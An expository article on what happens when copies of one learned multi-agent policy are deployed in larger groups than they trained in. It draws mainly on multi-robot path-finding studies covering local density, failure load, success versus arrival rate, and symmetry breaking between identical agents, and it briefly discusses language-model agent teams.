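# Shared-weight agents deployed in larger groups than they trained in

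## One policy, many copies: what changes when the group grows

Engineers who build groups of robots or software agents often train one decision rule and install a copy on every member. The copies usually learn in small groups, because training many agents at once is hard and takes a lot of computation, and then work in larger ones. Hsu, Jeong and colleagues (2020) treat this as the normal case for learned controllers in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Policies for Multi-Agent Control*. They trained simulated pursuers on problems with as few as four pursuers and four targets, then ran the same network on 1,000 pursuers following 1,000 targets.

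Two things can go wrong when shared-weight agents are deployed in a larger group than they trained in, and they are easy to confuse. The first comes from the number of agents. Eighty robots would crowd a small room even if each had a different controller. The second comes from the agents being identical, and it can happen in a group as small as two, since robots with the same controller can block each other even in an otherwise empty room.

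### The policy and the setting

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Agents share weights when they all run the same network parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then differ only in their observations, memories and instructions. Each running instance is a copy. The training group size, n, is the number of copies that interacted during training, and the deployment group size, N, is the number that interact in use or in a test. Using the policy at a new group size without further training is a form of zero-shot transfer.

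Researchers usually describe the setting as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. There is a set of agents and a world that is in some state, which no agent sees directly. At each step agent i picks an action from its own history $h_i$, the record of what it has observed and done so far. The actions of all the agents together form the joint action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then gets a new local observation, and the team as a whole gets one reward. Because every agent acts on its own history alone, the probability of a joint action is a product:

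$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

With shared weights, every $\pi_i$ in that product is the same function. Two copies with identical histories therefore choose their next action with the same probabilities, and if the policy is deterministic, they choose the same action.

The alternative is a central controller that picks the joint action directly. It can coordinate better, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot on a grid can move in four directions or wait, 8 robots have 390,625 joint actions and 80 robots have about $8\times10^{55}$. Decentralized execution, in which each agent chooses its own action from local information, avoids this problem. Most researchers combine it with centralized training, in which the learning algorithm runs in a simulator and can use any information, including the true state and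 the other agents' histories. The finished policy must work without this extra information. Amato says that nobody seems to have formally defined this combination, and counts weight sharing as an instance of it because agents that update a common network must communicate while they learn.

### Why designers share weights

*Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of sharing one policy among agents to a 1993 paper by Tan, and its use in deep networks to two groups in 2017. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) explain that using a single network reduces the number of parameters to train and makes training times tractable. The shared network also learns from every agent's experience. Hsu and colleagues add that this eases a common problem in group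 learning, which is that each agent's environment keeps changing as its partners learn.

A shared policy suits growing groups mainly because it isn't tied to any particular agent. Howell, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities*, call sharing a requirement for their purpose, since a new robot can use the existing policy without retraining.

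Sharing weights also has drawbacks. Christianos and colleagues found that indiscriminate sharing can hurt learning, depending on the environment, and they proposed sharing only among agents with similar abilities and goals. A benchmark study of simulated football, *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023), warns that shared weights can make players behave very similarly. To counter this, the researchers added an identity marker to each player's input, a row of zeros with a single 1 in that player's position. This works well enough for a fixed team, but if the row has eight positions, a designer who adds a ninth robot has to change the network or give two robots the same identity.

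### Inputs that do not depend on the number of agents

The same problem affects what an agent observes about the others. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs. If each other robot is described by four numbers, a group of 8 needs 28 inputs and a group of 80 needs 316, and the trained network has no weights for the extra ones. The order of the entries would also have to stay fixed, as Hsu and colleagues point out for lists of targets, even though swapping the entries for two identical robots doesn't change the situation.

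One solution is to limit each agent's input to a fixed local window. In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019), each robot receives a small map centred on itself, with one layer for obstacles, one for the robots in view and one for the goal, or its direction if it lies outside the window. Additional robots fill more cells in the second layer, but the input stays the same size. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*, Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2018) object that such maps mostly represent positions, that the cell size limits their precision, and that each additional property needs another layer.

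Their own solution is to average. The network turns each neighbour's data $x_i$ into a list of features $\phi(x_i)$ and passes on the mean over the m neighbours:

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(x_i)$$

The average has the same length for any number of neighbours m and doesn't depend on their order. A sum also has both properties, but if 79 neighbours replace 7 similar ones, it becomes about eleven times larger and may fall far outside the range the network was trained on. The average barely changes, but it doesn't show how many neighbours there are. Hüttenrauch and colleagues prefer the average because it doesn't scale with the number of neighbours, and in some of their set-ups agents transmit that number separately.

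Attention is a weighted version of the same thing. The network scores each neighbour by how well its data match what the agent currently needs, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the neighbours' data using those weights. A robot about to enter a doorway can give most of the weight to the robot coming the other way.

All of these techniques ensure that the network will run at the new size, but not that it will run well, as the pursuit experiments show. Hsu and colleagues used an attention network that accepts any number of targets, but for very large problems they also masked distant targets so that each copy's input looked more like the small problems it was trained on.

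*Post-Training Policy Replication* (Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara, 2026) tests policy copying in a game where agents collect objects on a grid. An earlier design had one input layer per agent plus two more, so the number of layers grew with the team. The researchers merged the agent layers into one, which left three layers at any team size. They then trained four agents with separate weights, picked one of the resulting policies and copied it to every agent in teams of various sizes. Averaged over the choice of which policy to copy, the copies did about as well as teams trained at the target size in groups of three, and slightly worse in groups of four and five. The number of agents cannot explain the loss at four, since the policies were trained in a group of that size. The likely cause is that four copies of one policy had replaced four policies that had learned to work together. Copying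 the best of the four policies more than made up the loss. The evidence for teams of six and eight is weaker, because the researchers had no trained teams to compare with and looked instead at maps of where the agents collected objects.

### Two ways of growing a group

The path-finding system PRIMAL trained 8 robots together. Suppose 8 robots are scattered at random on an open grid of 20 by 20 cells, and each sees a square window nine cells on a side. A robot away from the walls then has on average 1.4 others in its window. This is its local density, the number of other agents within its range of observation or influence.

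With 80 robots on the same grid, the average rises to almost 16. On a grid with ten times the area, about 63 by 63 cells, it is 1.6. Both tests have N = 80 and could be described as "ten times more robots", but for each robot the larger grid is close to the training conditions, while the original grid is more crowded than anything it encountered in training.

The 2019 path-planning study tested larger teams both on maps of constant size and on maps enlarged to hold density constant. On the constant-size maps, the researchers measured how much longer the robots' combined travel was than in a centralized planner's solution. For a policy trained with 4 robots, the excess was 5.0% with 4 robots and 18.5% with 14. For a policy trained with 12, it was 3.8% and 7.1%. Crowding therefore made travel less efficient under both policies, but much more so under the one trained with 4 robots. The researchers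 suggest that robots in larger teams collide more often and so have more to learn from, and that the communication links among just four robots are too unusual to generalize. On the enlarged maps, a policy trained with 10 robots showed no noticeable loss with 60.

A follow-up, *Message-Aware Graph Attention Networks for Large-Scale Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2020), used separate test sets for larger groups at constant density and for groups that become more crowded as they grow. Training again used 10 robots on a 20-by-20 map, or 0.025 robots per cell. The first set kept that density up to 100 robots, and the second placed 10 to 100 robots on a 50-by-50 map. On the second set, most versions of the attention network kept their success rate above 92% from 10 to 60 robots, which the paper presents as good adaptation to crowding. That seems generous, because 60 robots on that map make only 0.024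 per cell, slightly below the training density. Only the test with 100 robots, at 0.04 per cell, was more crowded than training. The two best versions reached 95% there, which is some evidence of adaptation, but at only 1.6 times the training density, compared with ten times for the 80 robots on the small grid above.

### What else changes with size

Local density is the change a single agent can observe. Other changes appear only in the group as a whole, and enlarging the map does not remove them.

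The first is the number of chances to fail. Path-finding studies usually report the success rate, the share of test instances in which every agent reaches its goal in time, so one stuck robot makes the whole instance a failure. If each robot arrives with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then all 8 arrive 92% of the time and all 80 arrive 45% of the time, even though no robot performs any worse. In the follow-up study, the best network had a success rate a little above 80% with 1,000 robots at training density. At least 98.6% of robots arrived in all the large-scale tests, even where a network's success rate was low. The same arithmetic applies to software. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) scores a text game by giving each language-model agent a one or a zero for its final choice and multiplying the results, so a single wrong choice makes the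 team's score zero. Ten agents that were each right 96% of the time, independently, would succeed together about 66% of the time.

A larger group also puts more demand on shared resources. Ten times the floor space does not relieve congestion if all 80 robots need the same loading dock, charging point or radio channel, or all read the same message board.

These effects come from the size of the group. Sharing one policy also makes the agents' choices coincide more often than independent choices would. Hsu and colleagues give an example in which two pursuers that cannot communicate both head for the closer of two nearby targets. To fix this, they trained a policy with some randomness, so that a pursuer occasionally goes for the other target. Identical agents often need to act differently in this way, and with more copies, a shared preference sends more of them to the same place.

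Correlation also changes how often the group fails, and not always for the worse. If the 80 robots above all failed in exactly the same situations, the whole group would arrive 99% of the time, compared with 45% if they failed independently, and none would arrive in the remaining 1%. The average number of arrivals is the same in both cases. Which is preferable depends on whether the operator is more concerned about a few stranded robots or about losing all of them at once.

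### Where language models fit

A language model can serve as the policy with little change to the framework. In the work that Amato surveys, the prompt is the agent's observation, the model's complete response is the action, and the limit on turns is the length of the episode. Copies of one model share weights, so they differ only in their prompts and histories. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) write the policy as $\pi(a_t\mid\theta,c_t)$, where every agent has the same weights $\theta$ but its own context $c_t$. Their "CEO" and its specialists are the same 120-billion-parameter model with different role descriptions and accumulated work.

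Most language models train in a group of one, so almost any joint deployment exceeds their training group size. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes current models as trained to reason and act within a single session. In that study's experiments, models acting as managers kept reverting to single-session behavior, for instance by asking a human user for permission to read files when they should have sent a worker to do it.

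The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the coordinating agent of Kimi K2.5 but kept the sub-agents' weights frozen, so only the coordinator learned from the group's results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists a reported maximum of 100 sub-agents for K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6. Zarov and colleagues instead trained all the agents together, up to nine at a time, and note that there is little work of this kind. For comparison, they cite an OpenAI effort on a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that ran about 10,000 agents at once.

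Language-model agents have no grid, so the most natural measure of local density is the number of other agents whose messages reach a given copy. In the Avalon-M1 system, each agent chooses whether to receive each channel's posts in full, as short previews, or only when someone addresses it by name. An agent can therefore keep the amount it reads roughly constant as the organisation grows, much as the number of robots in one robot's window stays roughly constant when the map grows with the team.

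There is some evidence that practice in a group matters. Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The same organisational set-up lowered the scores of Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, even though Nemotron 3 Super comes from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini. However, Avalon-M1-Mini had practised with these particular channels and hiring tools as well as with other agents, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two kinds of practice.

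## Path-finding robots: from 8 copies in training to 100,000 in tests

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of moving many robots across a shared map, each to its own goal, without collisions. In the usual version, the map is a grid and some of its cells are obstacles. At each time step, a robot moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell, and two adjacent robots may not swap places, because they would pass through each other. A robot that reaches its goal stays on the map, so it can block others. An instance is one map with a start and a goal for every robot, and it counts as failed if any robot gets stuck.

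Finding the solution with the least total travel is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large instance. Central planners compute good solutions rather than optimal ones. The best planners handle thousands of robots, but they usually compute the plan in advance and may have to replan if one robot falls behind. A learned policy lets each robot react to its current surroundings. Path finding is also a convenient way to test how extra copies affect a policy, because researchers can change the number of robots, the area of the map and the obstacles separately.

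### PRIMAL: eight robots in every training world

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the first successful learned policies for this problem. Each robot sees the 10 by 10 cells around it in four layers: obstacles, other robots, those robots' goals, and its own goal if that is in view. It also receives the direction and distance to its goal. The robots don't communicate.

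Each training episode used one of two methods, chosen at random. In about half of the episodes, the network learned by reinforcement. A robot away from its goal lost 0.3 points for each move and 0.5 for each wait, a collision deducted 2, and the robots gained 20 when all of them were on their goals. In the other half, a central planner called ODrM* solved the instance using the whole map, and the network learned to predict the planner's moves for each robot from that robot's local view.

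A robot rewarded for sitting on its goal tends to stay there even if the goal lies in a corridor that others need. The researchers therefore added a penalty of 2 for resting on a goal while blocking another robot. They counted a robot as blocking another if it lengthened the other's shortest path by more than 10 steps. They also favoured small, cluttered training worlds, where robots get in each other's way more often. Dropping the penalty, the imitation or the preference for small worlds made the policy worse.

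The training worlds were 10, 40 or 70 cells on a side but always contained 8 robots. The researchers then tested teams of 4 to 1,024. In an empty world of 160 by 160 cells, PRIMAL's success rate stayed near perfect up to 1,024 robots, while central planners became very slow beyond about 100. In a medium-sized world with few obstacles, PRIMAL still solved more than 60% of instances with 512 robots. In a small world packed with obstacles, its performance began to drop past 8 robots, while ODrM* could handle up to 64.

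Sartoretti and colleagues observed that robots performed worse as the number of other robots in view increased. They attributed this to having varied the size of the training worlds but not the size of the team, so the robots experienced little variation in local density. They thought varying the team size during training could correct this.

With 8 robots in a training world, each robot can see at most 7 others. If the robots are scattered at random, a robot in a 10-by-10 training world sees about 4 others on average, and a robot in the larger training worlds sees fewer than one. In the empty test world with 1,024 robots, the average is also just under 4. That test had 128 times as many robots as training, but a typical robot's surroundings were no busier than in the smallest training worlds. With 32 robots in a 10-by-10 world, the most the researchers allowed at that size, each robot would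 see about 17 others on average.

The three test results don't isolate the effect of crowding, because the worlds also differed in their obstacles. In a world without obstacles, two robots can go around each other.

Enlarging the map to keep the density low also caused a problem. No training world was larger than 70 by 70, and the robots at first did extremely poorly in worlds of 80 by 80 or more, where the distance to the goal was larger than any the network had received in training. Capping that input at 75 drastically improved the success rate, and the results above for the largest worlds include this fix.

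### When more neighbours come into view

Later systems trained with more robots. In *MAPF-GPT*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) used imitation alone. They used a central planner, LaCAM, to solve 3.75 million instances with 16, 24 or 32 robots on maps 17 to 21 cells wide, then trained networks of up to 85 million parameters to predict each robot's next move from its local view. They judged that the size of the training maps hardly matters for a decentralized policy but the density does, so they chose moderate to high densities.

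MAPF-GPT's network has a fixed-length input with room for 13 robots: the robot itself and the 12 nearest others in a window of 11 by 11 cells. Any others in the window are left out. On the training maps, a random scatter puts between three and nine others in the window on average, so the list is usually long enough. On a map of 32 by 32 cells, the average is about 10 with 100 robots and 15 with 150. In PRIMAL3's later tests on maps of that size, MAPF-GPT's success rate dropped substantially beyond 100 robots. The list fills up at roughly that number, but the density also passes the training range there, and the tests don't show which caused the drop.

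A network with room for every neighbour has a different problem, which *Pairwise is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026) calls attention dilution. Because attention weights add up to one, every irrelevant neighbour takes some weight from the relevant ones. Suppose one neighbour is about to cross the robot's path and scores 3, while the others are irrelevant and score 0. The important neighbour's weight is then $e^3/(e^3+m)$, where m is the number of irrelevant ones. With 5 of them the weight is 0.80, and with 40 it is 0.33, so the important neighbour makes up a much smaller part of what the network receives.

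The HMAGAT system sorts nearby robots into groups by location. The network combines information about the robots within each group and then weights the groups, so a crowd in an irrelevant corner counts roughly as one item. In a small constructed example, the researchers added up to four robots where they could not interfere. A robot's attention to its most important neighbour varied by 14.9% under ordinary attention and by 7.4% under grouped attention.

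HMAGAT was trained with the same team sizes and map sizes as MAPF-GPT, on about one hundredth of the data. At the highest density in a crowded warehouse map, it solved more than 75% of instances, while every other learned method in the comparison solved fewer than 11%. A version that differed from the ordinary attention network only in its grouping solved 39.8%, while the ordinary network solved 2.3%. Both solved every instance on a large game map and a street map of Paris. The grouping helped where robots were packed together, which fits the dilution account.

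These comparisons also relied on a repair step, because independent copies can propose conflicting moves. A procedure called PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) turns the proposals into a collision-free step. Robots claim cells in order of priority. If another robot is in the cell, it inherits the higher priority and has to find somewhere to go first. If it can't, the first robot tries its next choice. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) suggests that repair matters a great deal. In that study, large-scale imitation on 700,000 examples of hundreds of robots each gave unimpressive results, but a simple model trained in minutes and combined with PIBT-style repair far outperformed existing learned policies. The repair step therefore deserves some of the credit for the large numbers that follow.

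### PRIMAL3: routes, partners and repairs

*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) returned to small training teams. It started with 8 robots and then drew the team size at random from 10, 12 and 14, on maps 10 to 30 cells wide. After a first phase of pure reinforcement learning, a planner called LaCAM3 took over the moves of any robot whose policy was undecided, and the network learned from those corrections. A policy counted as undecided if it was less certain than one that gives its preferred action a probability of 90%.

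At each step, the system computes a shortest path for every robot as if it were alone, then compares the paths. If two paths use the same cell in the same direction, the overlap goes into a "following" graph. If the directions differ, or if one robot would be parked in the other's way, the overlap goes into a "conflict" graph. An overlap's weight falls the further ahead it is, but much more slowly in the conflict graph. Ten steps ahead, an overlap keeps about 35% of its weight in the conflict graph and 0.1% in the following graph.

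Each robot then selects one partner in each graph and keeps that partner until their paths no longer overlap. This solves the dilution problem because a robot has on average at most two links per graph, whether the team has 10 members or 100,000. The network blends information from robots going the same way, but for a conflict it calculates how the robot's own situation differs from its partner's. Two copies of the same policy need a difference like this for one to go and the other to yield.

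The last stage is a modified PIBT. When restarted at every step, ordinary PIBT keeps no record of which robots waited last time, so the same robot can have to wait repeatedly. He et al. give each robot a priority that grows with the time it has spent away from its goal, and add a learned term and the remaining distance to that priority. If a robot can't make its preferred move, the repair step uses the policy's ranking of the alternatives.

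The researchers measured what these parts contribute in mazes of 32 by 32 cells with 64 robots. The full system solved 93.5% of instances. It solved 88.0% with ordinary PIBT and 77.0% without the planner's help in training. Removing both graphs as well reduced this to 48.0%, and removing the information about paths and bottlenecks reduced it to 23.5%.

He and colleagues describe the policy as decentralized. The network does choose each robot's action separately, but much of its input isn't local. Computing that input requires knowing the whole map and comparing every robot's path. For example, one input is the number of other robots that a given robot would cut off from their goals. The researchers list the need for explicit access to the map as a limitation.

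The large tests used bigger maps for bigger teams, keeping 0.2 robots per cell and obstacles on 20% of cells. From 1,000 to 10,000 robots, PRIMAL3's success rate stayed between 95% and 99%, while HMAGAT's fell from 83.5% to 25%. Even the most crowded possible training map, with 14 robots on 100 cells, had only 0.14 robots per cell, so PRIMAL3 handled somewhat more crowding as well as far more robots.

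### The failure load

HMAGAT's fall looks like a policy breaking down at large scale. But a larger team also has more chances to fail, as in the earlier example of 8 and 80 robots. To see how much of the fall this explains, let each robot fail independently with the same small probability ε. The success rate with N robots is then

$$S_N=(1-\varepsilon)^N=e^{-cN},\qquad c=-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon$$

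Taking the logarithm turns this curve into a straight line:

$$\lambda_N=-\ln S_N=cN$$

He and colleagues call $\lambda_N$ the failure load. If each robot is as reliable in a large team as in a small one, a team with ten times the robots has ten times the load. If the load grows faster than the team, the robots are less reliable in the larger team.

HMAGAT's 83.5% success rate at 1,000 robots is a load of 0.18. If load grew in proportion to team size, it would be 1.80 at 10,000 robots, a success rate of about 16%. The measured rate was 25%, a load of 1.39, so each robot's share of the load was about a quarter smaller in the larger team. A straight line fits the loads well across all the team sizes tested, and He and colleagues conclude that HMAGAT's local behaviour did not suddenly deteriorate. PRIMAL3's load never exceeded 0.052 and, per robot, averaged about one-sixteenth of HMAGAT's.

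He and colleagues point out that the fit doesn't prove that robots fail independently. Failures could instead come from traffic jams that each strand, say, five robots. If jams form independently and their number grows with the area of the map, the success rate follows the same curve, because one jam is enough to fail an instance. The load then counts jams, and the success rate alone can't show how many robots are in each. The time limit also makes the fit harder to interpret. From the smallest to the largest test, the map became about three times as wide but the limit only doubled, and most of HMAGAT's failures are robots that keep moving without making progress until time runs out.

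He and colleagues also ran PRIMAL3 once with 50,000 robots and once with 100,000, at the same density, and it solved both instances. If the load per robot stayed at its 10,000-robot level, the chance of success would be about 77% with 50,000 robots and 60% with 100,000. Two successes are therefore unsurprising, and they leave the success rate at that size quite uncertain. They do show that a policy trained with at most 14 copies can coordinate about 7,000 times as many in simulation. The physical experiments used only eight real robots, in one case sharing a map with 92 virtual ones. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) has since extended the simulated record for learned policies to over one million robots.

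### More robots on the same map

The calculation gives a very different result when the map stays the same size. *STEAM* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PRIMAL2, a 2021 successor to PRIMAL with added movement conventions for corridors, in mazes of 40 by 40 cells. PRIMAL2 solved every instance with 32 robots and 98% with 64. With 160 robots it solved 19%, compared with the roughly 95% expected if each robot had remained as reliable as it was in the group of 64.

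The table applies the same calculation to several of these tests. Only the last column shows whether individual robots became less reliable.

| System and map | Robots | Robots per cell | Success rate | Failure load | Load per 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT, map grows with team | 1,000 | 0.19 | 83.5% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| HMAGAT, map grows with team | 10,000 | 0.20 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.14 |
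| PRIMAL3, 32×32 random obstacles | 100 | 0.10 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| PRIMAL3, 32×32 random obstacles | 300 | 0.29 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| PRIMAL3, 32×32 maze | 64 | 0.06 | 93.5% | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| PRIMAL3, 32×32 maze | 128 | 0.13 | about 50% | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| PRIMAL2, 40×40 maze | 64 | 0.04 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| PRIMAL2, 40×40 maze | 160 | 0.10 | 19% | 1.66 | 10 |

HMAGAT's load per robot hardly changed with ten times as many robots at the same density. In PRIMAL3's mazes, doubling the number of robots multiplied the load per robot by five, and in PRIMAL2's mazes, having 2.5 times as many multiplied it by more than 30. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that local density matters more than the number of robots.

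The rows are comparable only within each pair, because maps and time limits differ between pairs. PRIMAL3's load per robot was higher with 100 robots on the small random maps than with 10,000 on the large ones, although the small maps were less crowded. The small maps had more obstacles, up to 30% of the cells, and a time limit of 512 steps instead of 2,048. The figure for 100 robots is also based on only two failures in 200 instances. A robot density that is harmless among scattered obstacles is too high for the mazes, where corridors are one cell wide and robots cannot pass each other.

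Local density also depends on how the robots behave. Robots that can't get through bunch up, which the average number per cell doesn't show. Feng and colleagues measured the share of the other robots that were within a robot's observation range as it moved. For a small version of MAPF-GPT among random obstacles, that share was 0.22 with 64 robots (about 14 others in range) and 0.35 with 96 (about 33). Adding 50% more robots therefore more than doubled the crowding.

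Feng and colleagues then tried to spread the robots out without retraining them. Their method predicts where shortest paths will meet and makes those cells look less attractive to one of the robots. If there is no way around, it encourages one robot to delay. It also discourages moves towards cells that attract several neighbours. With 128 robots in the mazes, PRIMAL2's success rate rose from 53% to 75%, and with 160 it rose from 19% to 34%. In a warehouse with 192 robots, it rose from 86% to 99%. In a separate measurement on MAPF-GPT with 96 robots, the share within range fell from 0.35 to 0.32. The number of robots and the policy were the same in each comparison, so congestion must explain part of the original failures. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to the lower density, because the method also gives robots information about conflicts far outside their view.

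### Success rate and arrival rate

At 128 robots in the mazes, PRIMAL3 failed about half of the instances, but its arrival rate, the share of robots that reach their goals, was still close to 100%. An instance fails if even one robot misses its goal. If exactly one robot did so in each failed instance, the arrival rate would be 99.6%. A fleet of 10,000 in which 9,999 robots always reached their goals would have an arrival rate of 99.99% and a success rate of zero.

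The success rate therefore exaggerates a policy's decline when the only change is that it controls more robots. The arrival rate, by contrast, can hide a real loss of coordination. In the tests that removed parts of PRIMAL3, it stayed relatively high for most versions even where the success rate fell steeply. It also counts all robots that haven't arrived equally, although one stuck in the only doorway matters more than one that is late in an empty corner.

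Which measure to use depends on whether anyone can help the robots that haven't reached their goals. Sartoretti and colleagues had already noticed that when PRIMAL failed, most of the team usually arrived quickly and only a few robots didn't. They suggested that a central planner could finish the job, which is easy by then because most robots are on their goals and should stay there. The arrival rate is more useful to an operator who has such a planner. If nobody can intervene, a single stranded robot may stop everything behind it.

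### A shared field for 20,000 robots

In many warehouses the work never finishes, and a robot that completes one task receives another. The usual measure is then throughput, the number of goals that the whole fleet completes per time step. Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, trained a policy for this version of the problem with at most 140 robots on maps no wider than 32 cells, and tested it with up to 20,000 on a map of 256 by 256. (A separate policy for warehouses and other regular layouts trained with up to 160.)

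The design is centralized. At each time step, a single network takes the whole map as input, including every robot's position and goal, and produces scores for waiting or moving in each direction from each cell. Each robot combines these shared scores with its own shortest routes to get a probability for each move. Over a fixed number of rounds, an allocation step then adjusts all the robots' probabilities together so that the expected demand for any cell stays close to one robot. Finally, each robot takes its most probable move, and the simulator cancels those that still collide. Training with few robots and deploying with many raises the same question here as it does in decentralized execution.

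With 10,000 robots on six large layouts, the policy matched or came close to the best alternative on each, and beat it on several, in under 10 milliseconds per step. With 16,000 on the large random map, it had the highest throughput of all the methods tested. At 20,000, throughput fell abruptly to 32.6 goals per step with the usual allocation budget, compared with about 54 with 12,000 robots. The drop was proportionally larger in a small warehouse, from 9.5 goals per step with 700 robots to 1.1 with 1,000.

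There were more than 100 times as many robots as in training well before the decline. On this policy's training maps, robots occupied 17% to 34% of the free cells. On the large map, 16,000 robots occupy 31% and 20,000 occupy 38%, so the decline came roughly where the density rose above the training range.

That can't be the whole explanation, because on a map of 32 by 32 cells the policy still outperformed the alternatives with 600 and 700 robots, which filled 73% and 85% of the free cells. Choe proposes a more specific cause. Robots that want the same cell are linked, because a change in one robot's plan affects the others, and chains of these links form groups. The allocation step has to settle the competing claims within each group, and a fixed number of rounds is too few when a group extends across much of the map. The largest group averaged about 4 robots in training and had 97 on the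 32-by-32 map with 700 robots. On the large map, it had 33 robots when there were 16,000 in all and 3,641 when there were 20,000, so a 25% increase in robots made the largest group about 110 times as big.

Raising the number of rounds from 288 to 4,608 increased throughput at 20,000 robots from 32.6 to 42.0, and letting robots whose moves had been cancelled choose again brought it to 54.1. The time per step rose from 23 to about 300 milliseconds. Three training runs of the same design gave results from 40.0 to 67.5, so the average is a rough guide to how any one trained policy would perform. Because changing only the allocation recovered so much throughput, the network's learned scores were probably still useful at a density where the whole system had failed.

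Throughput, like the arrival rate, can hide robots that do badly. On the Berlin street map, 0.6% of the 10,000 robots completed no task in 2,500 steps, as did 0.3% on the Paris map. Most of these robots kept moving but never reached a goal.

Choe also tested RAILGUN, an earlier system that did fail partly because of the number of robots. Like Choe's policy, RAILGUN applies one network to the whole map, and its earlier reported tests used up to 256 robots. On the six layouts with 10,000 robots, it completed at most 0.01 goals per step, while Choe's policy completed 33 to 54. RAILGUN's input labels each robot with a number and gives the distance to its goal as a raw path length, so a large fleet on a large map produces values far outside the training range. Rescaling those two inputs raised its throughput to between 1.2 and 5.6 goals per step.

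## Two robots in a corridor: when identical agents must act differently

Crowding explains many of the path-finding failures described so far, but not why two robots fail to pass each other in an otherwise empty corridor. *Decentralized Master-Mind*, which presents the path-finding system DMM, tests this situation in a corridor one cell wide, with a single side cell where a robot can step out of the way. Two robots start at opposite ends and have to swap places.

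The researchers trained DMM and three other systems to imitate two solutions, one in which the first robot gives way and one in which the second does. The solutions share one state in which either robot could still give way. In that state, each robot either goes or waits. The swap works if one goes and the other waits. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, nothing happens.

The other systems, LC-MAPF, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT, produced all four combinations about equally often, so only about half of their joint actions were valid. Each robot had learned its own part correctly, since it went half the time in the test, as it did in the solutions. But the two robots chose separately, so often both went or neither did.

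The failure depends on the training data. The robots stand in different places, so they would have learned a reliable rule if the left-hand robot had gone first in every solution, but a planner that solves thousands of different instances is unlikely to be so consistent. The failure doesn't require shared weights. Two separately trained networks that each went half the time would do just as badly, because the robots would still follow the same probabilities and draw independently.

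### Why communication is not enough

In all three systems, robots exchange messages before acting, with four rounds of messages in LC-MAPF. The messages give each robot more information about the situation, but each robot still computes its own action probabilities and samples its own action from them. The probability of a joint action is therefore still the product of the robots' individual probabilities. In the corridor, each of these is 1/2, so each of the four combinations of actions has probability 1/4.

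The DMM researchers prove that even perfect training leaves a gap between the robots' joint behaviour and the behaviour in the demonstrations. They measure it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and split it into two parts:

$$\text{smallest possible gap}=\mathrm{TC}(A\mid X)+\sum_u I(A_u;X_{-u}\mid X_u)$$

Here A is the joint action in the demonstrations and $A_u$ is robot u's part of it. X is everything the robots know when they act, $X_u$ is what robot u knows and $X_{-u}$ is what the others know. The sum on the right is the loss from each robot not knowing what the others know, and messages can reduce it to zero. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the correct actions still depend on each other when every robot knows everything about the situation. In the corridor it equals log 2, or one bit, which determines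 who goes first. No description of the corridor contains that bit, so the robots have to generate it themselves, and both have to know it before they act.

### One of k

The same problem gets worse with more copies. Suppose k identical agents reach a doorway that only one can use at a time, and each goes with probability q, independently of the others. Any of the k agents could be the one that goes while the other k − 1 wait, so the probability that exactly one goes is

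$$P(k,q)=kq(1-q)^{k-1}$$

For a pair, the best choice is q = 1/2, which succeeds 50% of the time. The three systems in the corridor were therefore doing about as well as identical robots can if they draw separately. In a group of ten, the same policy succeeds with probability 10/1,024, or about 1%. In nearly all failures, two or more agents go at once and collide.

A designer can retune the policy for the larger group. Setting the derivative of P with respect to q to zero gives q = 1/k, and the success rate becomes

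$$P\left(k,\tfrac1k\right)=\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{k-1}\longrightarrow\frac1e\approx0.368$$

With ten agents, this is 38.7%, and with a hundred it is 37.0%. Retuning therefore recovers most of the performance lost in the larger group, but it can't remove the limit caused by the agents being identical. Ten agents with different policies, one that always goes and nine that always wait, would succeed every time without any communication.

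Retuning also requires each agent to know how many others are competing, which it can't tell from an average over its neighbours. Agents succeed less often if they assume too many competitors or too few. For example, two agents tuned for a group of ten succeed only 18% of the time, mostly because both wait.

If failed attempts are harmless, the agents can try again. The average number of attempts is 1/P, which is about 102 for ten agents at q = 1/2 and 2.6 after retuning. Retuned agents need fewer than 2.72 attempts on average, however large the group. Randomness is therefore a reasonable solution for radio messages, which a sender can repeat, but not for vehicles.

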